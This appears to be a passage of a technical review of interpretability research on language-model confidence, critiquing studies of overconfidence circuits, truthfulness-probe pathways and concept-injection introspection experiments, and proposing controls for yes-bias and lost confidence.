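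These results count against a completely separate mechanism for uncertainty, but they are weaker evidence about stated confidence, which Teplica and colleagues did not test. The probe learned to predict correctness from the same last-layer activations that determine the probabilities of the first answer token, so it may have detected token confidence, which would change along with accuracy. Two separate mechanisms would also fail together if they depended on the same early components and those components were damaged. The two functions also differed slightly, in that the attention heads carrying answer information to the end of the prompt were often in different layers from those carrying uncertainty information.

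### A circuit for overconfidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied stated confidence itself in *Wired for Overconfidence* and found more separation. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers subtracted the average logit of low ratings from that of high ratings. They selected wrong answers for which this gap shrank sharply when they put the correct answer in the prompt instead. They then estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the change.

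The top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, formed the circuit. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the logit gap. For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find a circuit for retrieving the answer. The two circuits shared only 3 of their top 10 components. The confidence circuit was concentrated in the middle and late layers, while the retrieval circuit extended into earlier layers.

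We should expect some of this separation on either account, because a model needs different late components to produce a rating and a name, even if both depend on the same earlier signal. A separate circuit that turns the signal into a number is therefore compatible with a first-order account.

A more informative test varied what replaced the model's wrong answer. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

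| Replacement | Example | Average change in logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The correct answer lowered confidence about as much as an absurd one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to whether the model had committed to the answer and is largely insensitive to whether the answer is true. Token probability offers a simpler explanation, since a model's own answer is usually more probable than any replacement. But "board game" should be much less probable than "priest", and it lowered confidence only slightly more. Either the rating was already near its minimum, or it depends more on whether the answer is the model's own than on a graded probability. Testing replacements with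 a known range of token probabilities could show which. The result is also limited because the researchers kept only cases in which the correct answer reduced confidence. In cases where it increased confidence, the top ten components were entirely different.

### Limits of intervention evidence

The effect of steering depends on its strength. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted half of their overconfidence vector from Qwen2.5-3B's activations, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.492 to 0.111. When they subtracted 80%, the gap was 0.170. They suggest that stronger steering disrupted other useful computations or magnified errors in the estimated direction. A test at one strength could therefore miss a real effect or produce side effects, so researchers should test several.

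Interventions can also create activations that the model would never produce on its own. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this by comparing activations before and after each intervention. In ordinary trials, 90% of pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.998 and 1.000. Weaker steering at the line break stayed within that range, at 0.999, but stronger steering fell outside it, at 0.992 to 0.994. They nevertheless describe all their interventions as within natural variation. The measure is not very sensitive, since activations from unrelated questions were already almost parallel. It is more reassuring that equally large shifts at the control token had no effect on confidence.

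Redundancy can make a component look less important than it is, as with the ablation in Magistral. Dependence between components has the opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, the individual effects of ablating Zhao and colleagues' top ten components added up to about 20.3, twice the original logit gap of 10.05. Ablating all ten together reduced the gap by only 8.5. If components form a chain, removing any one can break it, so adding up the separate effects counts the same loss repeatedly.

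The usual test of whether researchers have found the right circuit can also mislead. They replace the signals outside the circuit and measure its *faithfulness*, or how closely the output still matches that of the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found for the same task. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit with higher faithfulness reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The rate was highest for EAP-IG, which Zhao and colleagues used. Choosing the circuit with higher faithfulness in these pairs usually lost little performance, with an average loss of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. When the replacements were zeros, as in Teplica and colleagues' ablations, the rates rose to between 37.6% and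 44.1%, and the average loss reached 11.75 points for one method.

Geng and colleagues traced the problem to the replaced signals, which change the inputs of the remaining components. When they restored some of the original signals around each circuit in 100 selected persistent mistakes, the preference reversed in 96 cases, including 49 of the 50 whose replacements came from real prompts. A signal that is natural in one context can therefore disrupt a circuit in another. Their standard for the better circuit has a similar weakness, because it also came from runs with replaced signals. Researchers who compare a circuit for answers with a circuit for confidence should check whether the overlap stays the same under several kinds of replacement.

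## A claim of two truthfulness pathways, checked for confidence

Luo and colleagues concluded that truth probes get their information through two pathways, a *question-anchored* one from the question to the answer and an *answer-anchored* one within the answer's text. They trained logistic regression probes to detect false answers from 12 models on four question sets (PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions), with 2,000 training and 2,000 test examples from each.

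The experiments focus on a few key tokens. In the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?" these are "South Carolina" and "capital", and in the answer the key token is "Columbia". GPT-4o picked out the key tokens and was right 95.8% to 99.9% of the time in a manual check, depending on the type of token.

### The evidence for two pathways

The study began with *saliency*, an estimate of how much each attention link contributes to the probe's result:

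S(i, j) = |A(i, j) · ∂L/∂A(i, j)|,

where A(i, j) is the attention that position i pays to position j, and L is the probe's loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct label. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the saliency of attention to the key question tokens had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign of two mechanisms and tested the idea with three interventions.

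The researchers sorted the cases using *attention knockout*, which blocked attention to the key question tokens in every layer up to the one the probe used. They counted a case as question-anchored if its prediction flipped. The probe's probability changed substantially in these cases and hardly at all in the answer-anchored ones. Blocking attention to randomly chosen question tokens had much smaller effects in both groups.

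The *token patching* experiment took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced their key tokens with those of another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored cases. Within each group, patching random tokens caused fewer flips than patching the key ones.

In the *answer-only* run, the model received its own answer without the question. The probe's predictions changed greatly for question-anchored cases but stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored ones.

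Accuracy was higher for question-anchored cases, as was entity popularity on PopQA. A further probe could also tell the groups apart from the model's unmodified activations, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and the four datasets. The main patterns held when Luo and colleagues read activations at three different token positions and from either attention or MLP layers.

### One signal and a decision boundary

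A single graded signal could produce much of this evidence. This explanation is an argument from the study's methods, not a published finding, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose the probe's logit is positive when it classifies an answer as true, and knockout lowers every logit by 1.5.

| Logit before | Logit after | Probability of "true" | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.5 | 98% → 92% | No |
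| 1.0 | −0.5 | 73% → 38% | Yes |
| −2.0 | −3.5 | 12% → 3% | No |

Knockout has the same effect on all three answers, but only the middle one would count as question-anchored. Its probability falls by 35 percentage points, while the others fall by 6 and 9, so a chart of the average change in each group would show a clear split. The split would appear even if knockout only added random noise, because the study sorted cases by whether the probability crossed 50% and then compared how far it had moved. The split is therefore not independent evidence of two mechanisms.

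The *probe's margin*, the distance of its logit from zero, measures the probe's confidence in its label, not the model's confidence in its answer. The margin affects how the study sorts cases, and the model's confidence may explain why the resulting groups differ in accuracy.

Research on other classifiers confirms that margins largely determine which predictions flip. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved that a disturbance can change an image classifier's label only if the gap between its top two logits is at most √2 times the size of the change in the logits. In their experiments, the share of small image changes that left the label intact had an average correlation of 0.55 with this gap, but the correlation was 0.07 after they controlled for the highest class probability. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026)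 found that small edits to French inputs most often flipped the answers with the smallest margins in all six language models it tested.

A prediction's probability can also change a lot without changing the predicted label. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measured how text classifiers' outputs changed when only the computing set-up changed. The rate of label changes was 30.6% where the top two labels were nearly tied and 0.18% where they were at least 0.25 apart in probability. But the largest change in probability, 0.567, occurred in the group with the widest margins, where no label changed. An answer-anchored case could likewise depend heavily on the question even if its predicted label doesn't change.

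Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found a real example of one shift that affects all cases. They asked models that process images and text a yes–no question about an image, with and without an irrelevant passage. The margin m is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and the passage changed it to roughly am + b. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, and this line explained 90% of the variance. With these values, a margin of 1.0 becomes −0.5, which flips the answer to "no", while a margin of 4.0 becomes 1.15 and the answer stays "yes".

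A shared shift would also explain the patching result. Suppose patching lowers the probe's logit by 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that starts at 1.0 will flip 84% of the time and one that starts at 4.0 only 2% of the time, so the cases that flipped under knockout will tend to flip again. The random-token controls show that the key question tokens matter more than others, but a single signal could also depend mainly on those tokens.

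### Why saliency could have two peaks

Saliency depends on the probe's confidence because it uses the gradient of the loss. If s is the probe's logit, p is the probability it gives to "true", and y is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, then ∂L/∂s = p − y. By the chain rule,

S(i, j) = |A(i, j)| · |p − y| · |∂s/∂A(i, j)|.

The middle factor is small when the probe is confidently right. For a true answer, it is 0.018 at a logit of 4.0 and 0.27 at a logit of 1.0, so the answer with the lower logit will have 15 times the saliency even if the question affects both logits equally. The peak near zero may therefore consist partly of answers that the probe classified correctly with high confidence.

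The higher peak could come from confident mistakes, where |p − y| is close to 1. Such mistakes are likely because Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the number of training examples. A linear probe can therefore usually fit its training set perfectly and become overconfident on new questions. The ordinary probe for Llama-3-8B had an AUC of 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.70 on Natural Questions, so it made many mistakes on the two datasets used for the saliency analysis. Researchers could remove the influence of |p − y| by taking the gradient of the probe's logit instead of its loss.

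The shape of the distribution is also weak evidence by itself. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) note in *Good things peak in pairs* that two peaks often result from two processes, but that it is unclear which statistical test for two peaks should be standard. Luo and colleagues based their conclusion on smoothed density plots.

### Accuracy, popularity and recall

Question-anchored answers were more accurate than answer-anchored ones, although we might expect the opposite if cases flip because the signal behind them is weak. A constant shift can still explain this if the probe had already classed most answer-anchored answers as false. Suppose the probe is well calibrated, and 20% of answers have a logit of 4.0, 40% have 1.0 and 40% have −2.0. If the shift flips only the answers at 1.0, the flipped (question-anchored) group will be 73% accurate and the unflipped (answer-anchored) group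 41%.

The prediction reverses for a model that is usually right. With 60% of answers at 4.0, 30% at 1.0 and 10% at −2.0, the unflipped group is 86% accurate and the flipped group is still 73% accurate. If question-anchored cases are more accurate even when a model answers most questions correctly, the constant-shift explanation is probably wrong.

A second version of the one-signal explanation avoids this problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. False answers based on spurious associations produced activations much like those of true answers. If truth probes detect recall, then blocking the question's subject will remove the signal, and the probe will reclassify answers it had classed as true, even those with large margins. Blocking would not affect answers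 without a recall signal. These answers would be less accurate and concern less popular entities, and the probe's predictions for them would stay the same when the question is removed. On this account, "answer-anchored" means that the question provides no signal, and the explanation doesn't need a second source of evidence. Luo and colleagues could test this by counting how many answer-anchored cases the probe originally classed as true, since the recall account predicts very few.

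The probe's success at distinguishing the two groups is consistent with either version. If knockout shifts every logit equally and 85% of the unflipped answers started with a negative logit, the original truth probe's logit will separate the groups with an AUC of 0.85. A high AUC shows only that the difference can be decoded, though Luo and colleagues describe their result as the model's awareness of its own pathways.

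The groups almost certainly differ in stated confidence. As another measure of the limits of each model's knowledge, Luo and colleagues asked it to reply "yes" only if it could answer a question correctly with high confidence. The reply is therefore also a two-level confidence rating. The results followed the same trend as accuracy and were better for question-anchored cases. The study does not control for this rating, token confidence or the probe's margin when it sorts or compares cases. It uses token confidence only as a competing way to detect false answers.

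### Results that one signal explains less well

The answer-only run is the best evidence for a separate pathway. Removing the whole question should disturb the activations more than blocking a few of its tokens. If many answers that the probe classed as true keep nearly the same logit without the question, the recall account fails, and any constant shift must be very small. The model's evidence would then appear to come from the answer itself.

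However, the study measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the unchanged ones were correct. If the probe classifies almost every answer as false when the question is removed, its prediction will look stable for any answer it had already classified as false. Evidence in the answer's text should also let the answer-only predictions distinguish true answers from false ones within the answer-anchored group.

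The comparison with token confidence also favours the claim that the probes detect something more than the model's output probabilities. Luo and colleagues tested several scores based on the logits or probabilities of the key answer tokens. These are the AUCs of the best such score and of the ordinary probe:

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B: token score | Llama-3-8B: probe | Mistral-7B-v0.3: token score | Mistral-7B-v0.3: probe |
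|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

On PopQA, the source of the popularity result, a simple token score did almost as well as the probe in these two models. On HotpotQA it did much worse, so token confidence is unlikely to explain the whole signal there. The comparison omits logit margins and semantic entropy, and it uses token scores that were not fitted to the task. A strong probe signal could still come from a single source, such as recall.

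Treating the groups separately also improved detection. In Llama-3-8B, combining two probes, one trained on each group, gave an AUC 0.9 to 3.4 points higher than combining two ordinary probes. The grouping is useful, but two linear probes trained on different ranges of one signal can also fit a curved relationship better than a single line can. A fairer control would train the two probes on cases grouped by margin.

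### A matched test

A better test would measure how much the probe's logit changes, because counting flips can miss large effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that an intervention can reduce a logit difference by about 50% and still flip almost no predictions. Results can also differ between probabilities and logits. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, its ratio for the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference for the same patches.

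The researcher would compare cases with the same initial probe logit and similar token and stated confidence. Suppose they all start near 2.0, where the probe gives an 88% probability of "true". If knockout weakens one shared signal, they should all fall to about 0.5, with some noise. If there are two pathways, half might stay near 2.0 and half fall to −1.0. The average fall is 1.5 either way, so the researcher has to look at how the falls are distributed. To limit regression to the mean, the researcher should select the matched cases with one probe and measure the change with another, trained on different examples.

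Kalita and Singh ran a similar test on image classifiers. Among images with similar margins, how far a disturbance moved the logits predicted errors with an AUC of only 0.515, so it added almost no information about errors beyond what the margin provided.

Finding two clusters would show that cases differ in how much they depend on the question, but not that the stable cases use evidence from the answer. The researcher should therefore check how well the answer-only logits separate true from false answers in each cluster. If the two-pathway claim is right, the AUC should be well above 0.5 in the stable cluster and lower in the other. If the AUC does not differ between the clusters, the label "answer-anchored" is unjustified. The test should include confident errors, because otherwise nearly all the high-confidence answers will be true.

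A stable case may also have two sufficient sources of evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that when either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, disrupting one has no effect, but restoring either one in a fully disrupted run brings the behaviour back. The researcher could disrupt both the flow from the question and the answer's own content, then restore them one at a time. A case that recovers only when the answer's content is restored is answer-anchored. A case that recovers with either source can use both pathways, although the knockout test would label it answer-anchored.

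## Reports of injected thoughts and the model's confidence in saying no

Models normally answer "no" when asked about an injected thought, so anything that weakens the "no" will produce more reports of injected thoughts, whether or not the model has detected one. The yes–no logit difference is therefore the possible confound in these experiments, much as the probe's margin was in the study of truthfulness pathways.

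### The concept injection experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* made each concept vector from a single word, such as "bread" or "peace". The experimenter asked the model to talk about the word and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply, then subtracted the average for 100 other words. The main experiment used 50 concepts.

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say it detected a thought, and name the right concept. The claim of detection could not come after the name, because a model that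 had already written "bread" could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with injections about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

The study set four criteria for introspection:

1. *Accuracy*: the report correctly describes the internal state.
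2. *Grounding*: the report would change if the state were different.
3. *Internality*: the state affects the report from inside the model, not through text that the model has already written.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in this state before or while it reports it.

The study has only indirect evidence for the fourth. A vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes". The study infers that the model must first have registered something unusual about its state.

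That inference fails if concept vectors make "yes" more likely on any question, or reduce confidence in every answer. To test this, the experimenter injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

Another control tested whether the model claimed detection as an excuse to talk about the concept. Under the revised prompt, the model could discuss any concept if it had detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

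### How a weaker "no" can look like detection

The control with unrelated questions counted answers, and a count can miss a large change in the logits. Suppose an injection halves the yes–no logit difference on two questions:

| Yes–no logit difference | Probability of "yes" | Change in logits | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 → −4 | 0.03% → 1.8% | 4 | 1.8 |
| −2 → −1 | 12% → 27% | 1 | 15 |

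The first question moves four times as far in logits but only about an eighth as far in percentage points. If a model says "yes" 1.8% of the time, 40% of 50-trial experiments will contain no "yes" answers. Factual questions with obvious answers are likely to start far below zero logits, so they could shift a long way without changing the number of "yes" answers. A question about injected thoughts might start closer to zero, where a small shift produces many more "yes" answers.

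The objection has two versions. *Yes-bias* means that injection adds roughly the same amount to the yes–no logit difference on every question. *Regression to uncertainty* means that injection shrinks the difference towards zero, so the model becomes less sure of whatever it would have answered. Both raise the probability of "yes" on questions the model normally answers "no", but regression cannot make "yes" more likely than "no" because it cannot move the difference past zero. On questions the model normally answers "yes", a yes-bias strengthens the answer and regression weakens it.

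One prompt in the original study asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections. The model said "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept. The extra "yes" answers may have been correct, since something unusual was happening, but either version of the objection also predicts them.

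### Similar shifts on unrelated questions

*Detecting the Disturbance* measured logits in Llama 3.1 8B instead of counting answers. It injected a concept while the model read one sentence, then asked whether the model had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the yes–no logit difference was −3.96. The strongest injection, at the first layer, raised it by 3.19, increasing the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 32%.

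On factual questions whose answer is "no", the same injection raised the difference by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the shift on the detection question was on average 0.01 logits smaller than on the controls. If the study had compared injected trials only with the detection question's own baseline, it would have reported a detection accuracy of 97.3%.

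This is strong evidence of a shared shift in this model, but a general bias whose direction depends on the layer fits the data better than regression to uncertainty. When the injection came at layer 8 or later, answers to both kinds of question moved slightly further towards "no", by 0.1 to 0.4 logits on average, whereas regression would have moved them towards zero.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar finding by Victor Godet in Mistral-22B. Injection shifted the logits about as much on control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, as on the question about injected thoughts. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections above chance in a task without a yes-or-no answer.

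*Detecting the Disturbance* also used tasks of this kind. In one, the researchers gave the model ten sentences and told it that one contained an injected thought. The model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time (chance was 10%). In another, it had to pick which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and it was right up to 83% of the time (chance was 50%). The researchers swapped the two strengths within each pair of sentences, so a preference for the first or second sentence could not explain the result.

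A general tendency to say "yes" would not help a model choose the right sentence, so these results show that information about an injection's location and strength can reach the answer, although only when the injection is in the early layers. Explaining them does not require a special mechanism for self-monitoring, because ordinary attention to unusual tokens may be enough to solve both tasks. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other sentence.

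### Can models tell an injection from an unusual prompt?

If a model detects injections by inspecting its activations, it should be able to distinguish an injection from strange text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding a condition in which no vector was injected and the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

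In the first version of the test, the model could report either an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some injections and made few false reports on ordinary trials. But they also attributed the unusual prompts to injected thoughts. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention of either kind.

The second version added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. None of the three models reliably distinguished the two interventions. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Gemma strongly favoured "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect anomalies in general, without special access to their hidden states.

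A loss of confidence could explain the first result equally well, because an instruction to obsess about something might weaken the default "no" just as a vector does. The first version also gave the model no correct option for the unusual prompts, so "injected thought" was arguably the better of the two answers. The second version was fairer, but Llama and Gemma tended to favour one option regardless of the condition. They may have failed because they handled the three-way format poorly, even if their activations distinguished the two interventions.

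### Removing the vector before asking

A steering vector that is active during the answer can directly change the logits of "yes" and "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first message and a fixed reply. They switched the vector off before asking about an injection, so any effect on the answer had to come through the stored activations of the earlier tokens.

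With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The team then added a document that explained how a transformer could use its earlier states and included the abstract of the original study. With this document in the prompt, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

These changes are about 0.4 and 4.4 logits. The conversion is approximate because it uses averages over concepts that may have behaved very differently. Still, the gap is too large to be explained only by a baseline closer to zero. The document seems to have made the answer more sensitive to the injection.

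Control questions with obvious answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence against a general bias, but a rise from 0.01% to 0.2% would be a shift of 3 logits. Their four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a fairer control because the model was unsure about them before any injection. These moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than the question about injected thoughts. With the explanatory document, however, that question moved by 39.1 points, more than the uncertain controls did in any condition with that description of the injection.

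Two other results count against a simple bias toward "yes" or a loss of confidence. When the prompt contained a poetic text about attention, the probability of "yes" was 47% before injection and lower afterwards. A bias toward "yes" would have raised it, and regression toward 50% would have barely changed it. The team also read the residual stream at intermediate layers with the *logit lens*, which converts it into token probabilities as if the layer were the last. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64 before falling in the final layers, whereas regression could not have raised it above 50%.

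The test with random noise is less decisive. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. This rules out the idea that any disturbance of that size weakens the "no". But later layers may filter out random noise while concept vectors continue to affect the computation. A stricter control would use vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated text as much as the concept vectors do.

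Prompts can also change the model's default answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the rate of false reports rose to 97%. Researchers comparing prompts therefore have to measure the yes–no logit difference under each prompt without an injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also reply to the test with unusual prompts, pointing out that text manipulations change a model's hidden states just as injections do. A model that confuses the two may therefore have access to those states without knowing what caused the change. They claim only that the model can report interventions, and leave open whether it monitors its own states.

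### Hands, cows and other models

Factual questions also differ in format from the question about injected thoughts. The original prompt describes an experiment in which something happens on half of the trials, and this description might make a steered model more willing to say "yes". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald tested this with new control questions on Qwen3-235B, and tested one of the questions on Llama 3.1 405B as well. With 821 concepts, the detection rate at the best layer was 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. Neither model made a false report in 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

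In the first new control, the steered model read a conversation between a researcher and another model, then answered whether the other model had received an injected thought. Nothing in the conversation gave the answer. At many layers, the steered model said "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that reports at those layers probably come from a yes-bias specific to this kind of question.

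They then focused on layers and strengths where the model rarely said "yes" about the other model. They asked Qwen a new question, whether it had hands it could feel, after telling it in the prompt that the researcher would enable this sensation on half of the trials. Another new question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said "yes" to the hands question in 29% of trials and to the Trump question in 16.3% of coherent answers. At these settings, it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either false answer.

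The higher rate suggests that yes-bias is not the whole explanation, but the two questions may have had different logit differences before steering. "Yes" rates of 29% and 50% differ by only 0.9 in log-odds. If the unsteered model leaned 0.9 logits further towards "no" on the question about hands, the same shift from steering would produce both rates. Zero false reports in 30 trials cannot rule this out, because that result would be likely whether the true rate was 1% or 0.001%.

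Lederman and Mahowald have better evidence from the logit lens. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, injection often raised the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers. On factual questions, injection left this ratio at or below its normal level in most layers. The logarithm of the ratio is the yes–no logit difference, so a shift is visible even when the model is confident in "no". Yes-bias and regression to uncertainty both predict a rise on the factual questions, so neither easily explains this result. Testing for a bias specific to the format would require the same measurement on the questions about hands and the cow.

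In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald found that at some layers, the models said "yes" much more often about themselves than about the other model. They took this gap as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. But the prompt about the other model was also longer. Similarly long prompts about the model itself lowered the "yes" rates at early layers to about the same level, so prompt length could explain the gap. A short prompt about another model raised the rates, though they often stayed below those for the model itself. Lederman and Mahowald still see some support for direct access in this remaining gap, but with less confidence, because small changes to the prompt had such large effects.

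### A direction that resembles confidence

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for confidence in the injected vectors. It divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma 3 27B detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often, then subtracted the average vector of one group from that of the other. The logit lens associated one end of the resulting direction with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other end with "confused" and "ambiguous". The researchers suggest that the direction represents something like confidence.

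If the direction points from the undetected concepts to the detected ones, as the description implies, the vectors that produce the most reports would push the model towards "knowledge" and away from "confused". This is the opposite of what we would expect if the reports came from lost confidence. It is only weak evidence, though, because the words associated with a direction are a rough guide to its effect on later layers.

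The team next tested how much the direction matters. They split each vector into a part along the direction and a remainder, and swapped one part at a time between the two groups:

| Swapped part | Detected concepts | Undetected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Along the direction | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Both parts affect detection by similar amounts, so a single direction does not explain the reports. But the remainder may still affect the model's confidence, because one direction may not fully capture confidence.

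The team also steered with the difference between two concept vectors, and with the negative of that difference. If detection depended on how far a vector pointed along a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two should trigger a report. Both triggered reports in 23.3% of pairs of detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of undetected ones.

This is good evidence against a linear yes-bias, in which reversing a vector also reverses its effect on the answer. It is not evidence against the lost-confidence explanation, because a disturbance in either direction could weaken the default "no". Similarly, in the original study, the negatives of concept vectors triggered reports about as well as the vectors themselves.

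### Gate features and the default "no"

The team used *transcoders* to find out how an injection changes the answer. Transcoders approximate an MLP's computation with a large set of features that are easier to interpret. The team identified the 200 features that pushed the output most strongly towards "no" and called them *gates*. Gates are often most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger in either direction. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, which the team called *evidence carriers*, respond to particular kinds of injection and suppress the gates.

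When the team injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly favoured "yes" made no meaningful difference.

The circuit therefore produces a report mainly by removing support for "no", which is close to the mechanism proposed in the confidence objection. Many of the gates also respond to text just before or within negative answers, so they may represent a general "no" that isn't specific to injections.

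Results from different stages of training are also consistent with regression to uncertainty. The base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one. With an injection, the rate was 39.5% to 41.7% at every strength except the highest. A general bias toward answering yes should have raised the rate, whereas regression to uncertainty should have barely changed it, because the model was not confident in answering no to begin with.

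After an earlier stage of fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B reported injected thoughts 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it reported them 9.8 points more often with an injection. Regression toward a 50% "yes" rate would explain the earlier result if the unsteered model already answered "yes" more than half the time. Incoherent answers could also have contributed, because the grader counted them as failures to detect the injection.

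Ablating the direction associated with refusals made Gemma more willing to report injected thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well the model distinguishes trials with an injected thought from trials without one. If the original false-report rate was 0.1%, d′ was 1.85 before the ablation and 1.81 after it. The ablation would then have lowered the model's threshold for saying "yes" without improving its evidence. This estimate depends on the assumed rate, because d′ is undefined when the false-report rate is exactly zero.

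A lower threshold explains why reports become more common, but not why an injection raises their rate above the false-report rate. Regression alone cannot explain the highest rates either, because it can raise them to at most 50%, and Gemma detected an injection of "trees" in 97% of trials. Once the gates are suppressed, either a signal from the injection or a tendency that the gates normally hold back must favour "yes".

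### Is gate suppression detection or lost confidence?

If an injection suppresses the gates only when the model is asked whether a thought was injected, the suppression is part of a response to that question. If it suppresses them equally on any question the model answers "no", lost confidence is the better explanation. The main experiments measured the gates when the model was asked about injected thoughts, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

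A better test would use control questions with the same yes–no logit difference before injection, and would include questions whose normal answer is "yes". Asking whether this was a trial *without* an injection reverses the correct answer while keeping the subject the same. Suppose every question starts at −4 or +4. A yes-bias adds 3, regression divides the difference by 4, and detection moves it by 3 towards the correct answer about the injection:

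| Question | Before | Yes-bias | Regression | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a thought injected? | −4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Factual question, answer "no" | −4 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Was this a trial without an injection? | +4 | +7 | +1 | +1 |
| Factual question, answer "yes" | +4 | +7 | +1 | +4 |

All three explanations predict the same result on the first question, which most of the experiments asked. The factual question with the answer "no" separates detection from the other two, and either question that starts at +4 separates yes-bias from regression. A real model may combine all three effects, in which case the researcher should subtract the shift on matched controls from the shift on the injection questions. The controls should include questions like the one about hands, because factual questions do not include a description of an experiment.

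The researcher should record the gates on all four questions. If an injection suppresses them equally on each, they probably represent a general "no". Copying the suppressed values into a run with a factual question would show whether they also make a false "yes" more likely there. Even if they do, a detector specific to injections could be acting through general gates, so the researcher would also have to check whether the evidence carriers suppress the gates more when the question is about an injection.

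Researchers could also test this by making the model unsure without injecting anything, for example by giving it contradictory information about the experiment. If the gates fall and reports of injected thoughts become as common as they are with injection at the same yes–no logit difference, uncertainty is enough to produce the reports.

A model could detect an injection through its own loss of confidence if it treated unexpected uncertainty as a sign of interference. Confidence would then be a step on the causal path from the injection to the report. Such a model could report injections accurately, but it should also mistake an unusual prompt for an injection whenever the two made it equally uncertain. Researchers could test this by repeating Singh and colleagues' three-way comparison with prompts and injections that weaken the model's "no" on unrelated questions by the same amount.

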